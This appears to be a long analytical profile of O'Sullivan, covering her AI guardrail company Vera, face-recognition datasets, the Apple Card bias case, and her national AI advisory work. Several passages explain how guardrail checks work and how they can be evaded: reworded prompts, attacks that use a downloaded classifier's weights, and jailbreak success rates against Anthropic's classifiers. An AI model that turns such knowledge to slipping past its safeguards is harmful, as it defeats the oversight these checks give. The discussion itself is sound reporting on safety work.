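Suppose a clinic employee wants help answering a patient's complaint. She pastes in the whole email, with the patient's name and diagnosis, and accidentally includes a password from her notes.

Vera scans the text before it leaves the clinic. According to FinSMEs (2023), the software looked for personal and health information, passwords, access keys, intellectual property, hacking attempts and tasks outside company policy. O'Sullivan told AlleyWatch that it can then block the request, redact part of it or transform it. Here it might delete the password and replace the patient's name with a placeholder. If the clinic's policy bans sending medical details to any AI model, Vera would block the whole request.

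Vera then routes the text to a model. The clinic might allow medical text only on a model it runs itself and send everything else to whichever outside model is cheapest or fastest. Because the policy is stored in Vera rather than in any one model, the clinic can change suppliers without rewriting its rules. Finally, Vera scans the draft reply for toxic or biased language, banned keywords and anything "off-brand" before the employee sees it.

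Vera's *Enforce Policies* describes the checks as a blend of "deterministic, probabilistic, and agent-based techniques". A deterministic check is a fixed rule, such as one that looks for 16 digits in the pattern of a card number. It is predictable and costs little to run, but it misses a number spelled out in words. A probabilistic check is a statistical classifier that gives the text a score, say 0.83 for medical content, and acts if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more but also blocks more harmless text. An agent-based check gives a language model the policy and has it reason about the case in several steps. This handles context best, but it is slower and costs more, and because it relies on a language model, a cleverly worded request may get past it.

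Vera's first version relied partly on OpenAI's models. O'Sullivan later announced on the company's blog that it had moved entirely to open models, and said the reason had "nothing to do with ethics". The change suits a privacy product because Vera could run open models on servers that it or its customer controls, instead of sending the text it is supposed to protect to an outside company for inspection.

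Open models carry a security risk, however. When OpenAI released safety classifiers for anyone to download in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that attackers who have a classifier's weights can more easily find prompts that make it fail to apply its policy. Vera would face the same risk if it used public models without changing them.

### Misses and false alarms

Guardrails can work well against a narrow target. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a system that screens requests and answers, mainly for help with chemical and biological weapons. It cut the success rate of 10,000 prompts designed to get past a model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added about 24% to computing costs. But attackers can keep trying, and this was a leading AI developer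 protecting its own model. A small company that must catch everything from leaked passwords to off-brand jokes, on any customer's model, has a harder job.

For ordinary business use, false alarms may be a bigger nuisance than missed violations. Suppose a company's employees make 50,000 requests a month, and 500 of them (1%) break policy. A guardrail that catches 90% of these stops 450 and misses 50. If it also wrongly blocks 2% of the other 49,500, it raises 990 false alarms. More than two thirds of the requests it blocks would then be harmless, and employees who are wrongly blocked often enough start looking for a way around the guardrail.

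### A small business

Vera opened its product to all customers in October 2024 as the AI Gateway. O'Sullivan said in VentureBeat's *Vera AI launches ‘AI Gateway’ to help companies safely scale AI* that it was handling "tens of thousands" of requests a month for "a handful of paying customers". Vera charged one cent a call. At that price, 50,000 calls a month would bring in $500, less than an engineer's salary, though some customers may have paid separately for Vera's managed chat service. The fee also meant that routing saved a customer money only if it cut the average cost of a request by more than a cent, and many short requests cost less than that to begin with.

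The launch is the last dated evidence of Vera doing business. Mozilla's *Building a balanced portfolio*, part of its 2024 annual report, lists the company among its investments. An undated biography from Northern Kentucky University still describes O'Sullivan as chief executive of Vera, "the AI reliability platform", and its wording suggests that it was written after the Biden administration ended.

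Arthur grew much larger, at least in funding. It raised $42 million in 2022, according to Welcome to the Jungle. Around 2023, Work-Bench counted three of the five largest US banks and the Defense Department among its customers, and Arthur was adding products for generative AI, which brought it into Vera's market. Wenchel is the only founder still listed on Arthur's undated *Our Team* page, which has 17 names. He gave the same number of staff in December 2020, when he expected to more than double it within a year.

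### Brakes that sell the car

Both companies openly acknowledged that safeguards help to sell AI. In Arthur's 2020 press release, Mike Volpi of Index Ventures said that with better guardrails teams could "deploy more quickly without being reckless". O'Sullivan began Vera's *A Letter From Our CEO* with the racing driver Mario Andretti's remark about drivers who think brakes are for slowing the car down. She called Vera a "gummy vitamin", good for the customer but sweet enough to buy. She argued that companies will not adopt even excellent safety tools if they are slow or expensive, so Vera combined its protections with features that save money.

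This is a convincing account of how companies buy software, but whether guardrails reduce harm depends on how much more AI those companies then use. O'Sullivan's point about the scale of autonomous weapons applies here too. If a guardrail halves the rate of harmful mistakes but the company triples its use of AI because it feels reassured, more people are hurt than before. The point is weaker here, though, because additional uses of AI can also help people and many companies were going to expand their use anyway.

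Vera's marketing went too far. The letter promised that customers could move at "light speed" because they would know that "the worst AI risks are under control", a promise no guardrail can justify. O'Sullivan had been more careful as head of Parity, when she told Aatresh and Hoffer that the tricky part was working out which tools offer safety and which only claim to.

The customer also decides what counts as a risk. Norman presented this as an advantage because a business could set its own limits without relying on another company's choices. But the software can run a careless policy as well as a strict one, and a lender can ignore an alert from its monitoring system. An applicant the lender wrongly refuses is not the software's customer and will probably never hear about the alert.

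## Surveillance, regulation and advice to the US government

While O'Sullivan was selling monitoring software at Arthur, she also worked for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (STOP), which campaigns and sues over surveillance in New York, especially by the police. The lawyer Albert Fox Cahn founded STOP in 2019. The group pushed for the city's POST Act of 2020, which requires the police department to disclose its surveillance tools and publish its rules for using them. By her own account, O'Sullivan was STOP's first staff member. She was its technology director until May 2021, when she left both STOP and Arthur.

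### Exposing.ai

In January 2021 STOP and Adam Harvey, an artist and researcher in Berlin, launched Exposing.ai. The website lets people check whether their photos on Flickr were included in datasets that researchers use to develop face recognition.

A woman who posted her wedding photos on Flickr in 2009 can search the site for her username, a photo's address, or a tag she attached to the album. If the text exactly matches a Flickr identifier recorded in the datasets, the site displays the photo by loading it from Flickr, without keeping a copy. A wedding guest who never uploaded anything can search for the tag, though this takes longer because one photo can have dozens of tags, but a guest who knows neither the tag nor the photographer's username has no way to search.

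The site doesn't use face recognition. Harvey had tried it in an earlier version, which never worked as intended, and he and STOP tested the idea separately before rejecting it. Harvey's *FAQ* gives three reasons. Many of the photos dated from 2004 to 2014, so the people in them had aged by at least seven years. The software works less well on women and on people who aren't white. Even the best software finds only people who look similar, so someone wearing glasses will probably match other people wearing glasses. A face search would also have been odd for an anti-surveillance group to run, since anyone could have used it to look up anyone else.

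Accounts differ on how much of this was O'Sullivan's work. The New York Times, in an article excerpted in Price's *Digital Privacy* (2021), called her one of the site's creators. The site's credits, in Harvey's *About* (2021), list only Harvey as creator and acknowledge O'Sullivan and six others for guidance, feedback and discussions. Harvey had developed the search engine during research fellowships in 2020 before teaming up with STOP, so O'Sullivan probably contributed more to the public launch than to the search engine.

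One of the datasets is MegaFace, which researchers at the University of Washington created in 2015 from a collection of 99.2 million Flickr photos. According to Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021), the dataset contains 3,311,471 photos from 48,383 Flickr users. By 2016, more than 300 research groups were using it. Those who downloaded it or requested it included the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, Europol, the Turkish police and the chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces.

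Finding a photo on Exposing.ai does not remove it from MegaFace. The university has stopped distributing the dataset, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. If the woman deletes her wedding photos from Flickr, they remain in those copies, though they disappear from Exposing.ai because the site has nothing left to load. A match also doesn't show what anyone did with a particular photo, since a company may have altered the dataset before using it.

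There is a decent case for using such photos in research. The people who uploaded them had chosen Creative Commons licences, which let others copy and share a work on certain conditions. The researchers who assembled the original collection wanted data that anyone could legally use. A public dataset also lets a small university lab compare its methods with those of a company that has millions of private photos. A group in Madrid used MegaFace to build another dataset for training face recognition that discriminates less.

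O'Sullivan replied, in effect, that the people in the photos had never agreed to this. She told the Times that "some of their most intimate moments have been weaponized". IAPP's *Tool identifies whether facial recognition systems used images* reports that she and Harvey hoped for laws against the mass collection of personal data. The site can't show that any single photo was "weaponized", but her point about consent is a good one. Harvey found that 69% of the photos in MegaFace had licences that barred commercial use. All of them required credit to the photographer, which the dataset did not give.

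Following the licences exactly would not have solved the problem, because the photographer chooses the licence, not the people pictured. MegaFace has 672,057 identities, about 14 for each Flickr account. Even if every account holder appears in it, more than nine in ten of the identities belong to somebody else. This figure is rough, because one person can appear in several albums. Creative Commons said in 2019 that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy. A privacy law could give rights to the people in the pictures, which is closer to what O'Sullivan wanted.

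### White House rules and the Apple Card

In January 2020 the White House proposed ten principles for agencies that might regulate AI. Under the principles, agencies should consult the public and rely on scientific evidence but avoid over-regulation, according to Axios' *White House pushes light-touch regulation for AI* (2020). In an article for VentureBeat, O'Sullivan argued that the principles did not go far enough.

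The argument for light regulation is that agencies cannot foresee what a new technology will be good for. The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House’s AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?* (2020) described the principles as a continuation of "permissionless innovation", under which companies can release a technology without first proving it safe. This had been the American approach for more than two decades, and the White House thought it also served national security. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* described the final guidance of November 2020 as reasoned and reasonable in scope, but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation.

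A dispute over the Apple Card illustrates what O'Sullivan thought existing law was missing. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's. According to Banking Dive, the couple filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, said it had no information about applicants' sex. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) describes this as a weak defence and calls it "fairness through unawareness". The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Reducing bias in algorithmic decisions cannot rely on blind approaches* uses the same term for leaving out sex or race in the hope of preventing discrimination.

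Other data can still carry the same information. Suppose a lender offers a $10,000 limit to people who have long had credit in their own name and $4,000 to everyone else. Of 100 men, 80 have a long history. Of 100 women, only 50 do, because more of them have used a card on a husband's account. The men's average limit is 0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $4,000 = $8,800. The women's is 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $4,000 = $7,000, about 20% lower, although the lender never asked anyone's sex. The lender has a reason for its rule if people with short histories default more often, but if they repay just as reliably, the rule lowers women's average limit without good reason.

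New York's Department of Financial Services cleared Goldman in March 2021 after analysing data on about 400,000 applicants from the state. It found that women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. According to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021), the department found no unlawful disparate treatment (judging people by their sex) and no unlawful disparate impact (harming one sex through a neutral rule without adequate justification). The bank said it had relied on factors such as credit scores, income, debts and missed payments.

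The lender in the example would do well in that comparison, because a woman with a long credit history gets $10,000, just as a man does. Comparing similar applicants doesn't reveal whether the characteristics themselves put women at a disadvantage. The regulators were aware of this, and Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021) quotes their warning that the data behind a model "can perpetuate unintended biased outcomes". Linda Lacewell, who headed the department, said in a statement published by Crowdfund Insider (2021) that credit scoring and lending law needed "strengthening and modernization". She noted that people who use a spouse's account may wrongly believe they share the spouse's credit profile.

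O'Sullivan went further in a TechCrunch article that August, *How the law got it wrong on Apple Card*. She argued that the regulators had applied outdated law and that their tests fell well short of what a modern auditor would do. She also wrote that she had no doubt the Apple Card's algorithm and every other credit-scoring algorithm on the market discriminated. Lacewell had more or less conceded the first point. The claim about discrimination is too confident, because O'Sullivan had not examined the model or its data. She was also running Parity by then, which sold audits.

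It also depends on what "discriminates" means. Kumar and two of O'Sullivan's former colleagues at Arthur, Hines and Dickerson, note in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) that machine learning can encode many versions of unfairness. The lender in the example is fair if fairness means treating people with the same credit history alike, and unfair if it means giving women and men the same average limit. Federal policy has since moved away from the sort of change O'Sullivan wanted. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases a lower priority.

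### The National AI Advisory Committee

In April 2022 the Commerce Department appointed O'Sullivan as one of the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists her under Parity. The committee's legal basis is section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Congress passed the act as part of a defence bill over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021, although FedScoop reported that he signed it. The committee advises on competitiveness, research, the workforce, legal rights and other subjects, but it cannot make rules.

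The advisory committee's members came from universities, civil society groups, the AFL-CIO union federation and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. O'Sullivan and Navrina Singh of Credo AI both ran companies that helped customers govern their AI, so they stood to gain business from stricter rules. Such a committee needs people who know the industry, but its members' business interests are a reason to look at who would profit from its advice.

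NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025) gives O'Sullivan's term as April 2022 to April 2025. It lists her as a member, but not a chair, of the working group on rights, trust and safety. It does not list her as a member of the separate subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, the subject closest to her work at STOP.

By May 2024 the committee had produced 18 sets of recommendations and held 26 public sessions, by the count in NAIAC (2024). Several of the titles in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of its work, concern matters that O'Sullivan had campaigned or written about:

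- In November 2023 the committee recommended a system for reporting harm from AI.
- In February 2024 it recommended that agencies publish their policies for using high-risk AI. It also wanted to narrow two exceptions to the government's inventory of AI uses, one for sensitive law enforcement and one for common commercial products.
- In May 2024 it recommended public summaries of how agencies use high-risk AI.
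- In September 2024 it made a recommendation on field-testing AI tools for law enforcement.

None of the archived titles is about autonomous weapons. The committee issued its advice collectively, and its list of publications does not show what O'Sullivan wrote or argued for.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI put some of the advice into effect. "We were there," O'Sullivan wrote of the signing on Vera's blog. NAIAC says the order adopted many of its recommendations, including a chief AI officer in each agency, a White House council on AI and wider use of NIST's guidelines for managing AI risk. Other advisers had also pressed for some of these measures. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but his administration's guidance that April kept the chief AI officers.

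Eight days after the revocation, the committee voted for a draft report to the new president on ten priorities. The first of their common themes was competitiveness and innovation, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The committee was evidently trying to stay useful to a president with different aims, and it doesn't seem to have worked. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page last updated in July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings and gives an email address for requesting a list of members. Four people who joined in September 2024 had terms until September 2027.

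NAIAC still formally exists, although the Trump administration has cut more than 100 science-focused committees, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). NIST still invites nominations, and says members may have to advise on Trump's AI Action Plan. Congress may revise the committee's mandate, since the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) announced a January hearing to inform the act's reauthorisation. Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

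### Which risks come first

In her 2019 ACLU essay, O'Sullivan told readers not to picture the Terminator, which would require artificial general intelligence (AGI). She described AGI as "basically, a sentient being" and did not expect it in her lifetime. The term more commonly means a system that can match or outperform people across a very wide range of tasks, whether or not it is sentient.

Early in 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and some users published conversations in which it seemed to have moods. In *The Conversation About AI is Off the Rails*, O'Sullivan (2023) called the resulting talk of sentience a "huge distraction". She wrote that the chatbot was a statistical model that predicted the next word, and that the risk of it physically wiping out humanity was close to zero. She worried more that it invented facts and sources,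 because people would see them in a search engine they trusted. She also raised concerns about the exploitation of artists and fake pornography of real people. She wanted senators to question Microsoft's chief executive, and companies to bring in experts before releasing such products.

She applied the phrase "existential risks" to weapons accidents, propaganda, discrimination, unequal access to health care and credit, and automated surveillance. People who worry about existential risk usually mean threats to human survival. Most of the harms she listed are serious but do not threaten it. By giving the phrase a new meaning, she avoided arguing with them over whether later systems could threaten human survival.

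NAIAC took a similar position that October in *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), which holds that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks", or crowd out AI's benefits. The same month, NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) described dangers to jobs, privacy, civil liberties and global security. The committee had also heard the opposing case from Larsen (2023), who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and warned of a significant chance of catastrophic danger from AI within three to ten years. Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) pointed out that the law requires the committee to advise on progress towards AGI. By May 2024 the committee had adopted recommendations on AI safety, and NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) lists O'Sullivan among the members.

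Her tone had changed by the time she wrote a letter as Vera's chief executive. She wrote that working within government had changed her, that it is "far too easy to criticize AI from afar", and that she now saw how much harder it is to build. The letter introduced a longer essay, published on her personal blog the same day, setting out what she called a pragmatic vision of a "beneficial, accelerated AI future". Neither has a firm date, but Vera's blog lists the letter after its post on Biden's order, so both came out after October 2023.

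The remark is odd given her history, because she had criticised Clarifai while working there and had been building AI products for years. In early 2023 she had wanted regulators and senators to restrain the companies, but the letter, which was also an advertisement, offered companies a way to move faster. She did not use it to retract anything she had said about weapons or surveillance, so her view of the dangers may have changed less than her view of how to deal with them.

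Her 2019 expectation about AGI now looks wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a stricter standard in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) and still gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even if AI meets neither standard in the next 13 months, that would not vindicate O'Sullivan's forecast, which covered several decades.

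She could reply that her definition required the AI to be sentient, while neither forecast does. That doesn't help much with the question of risk, because an AI can be dangerous without feelings. Her case against autonomous weapons never depended on AGI, since a drone running far simpler software can pick the wrong target. But her 2023 ranking of risks, which put discrimination and surveillance first, was easier to defend when far more capable systems seemed a lifetime away. If they are a few years away, she needs another argument for that order, perhaps that police and armies would be among the first to use them.
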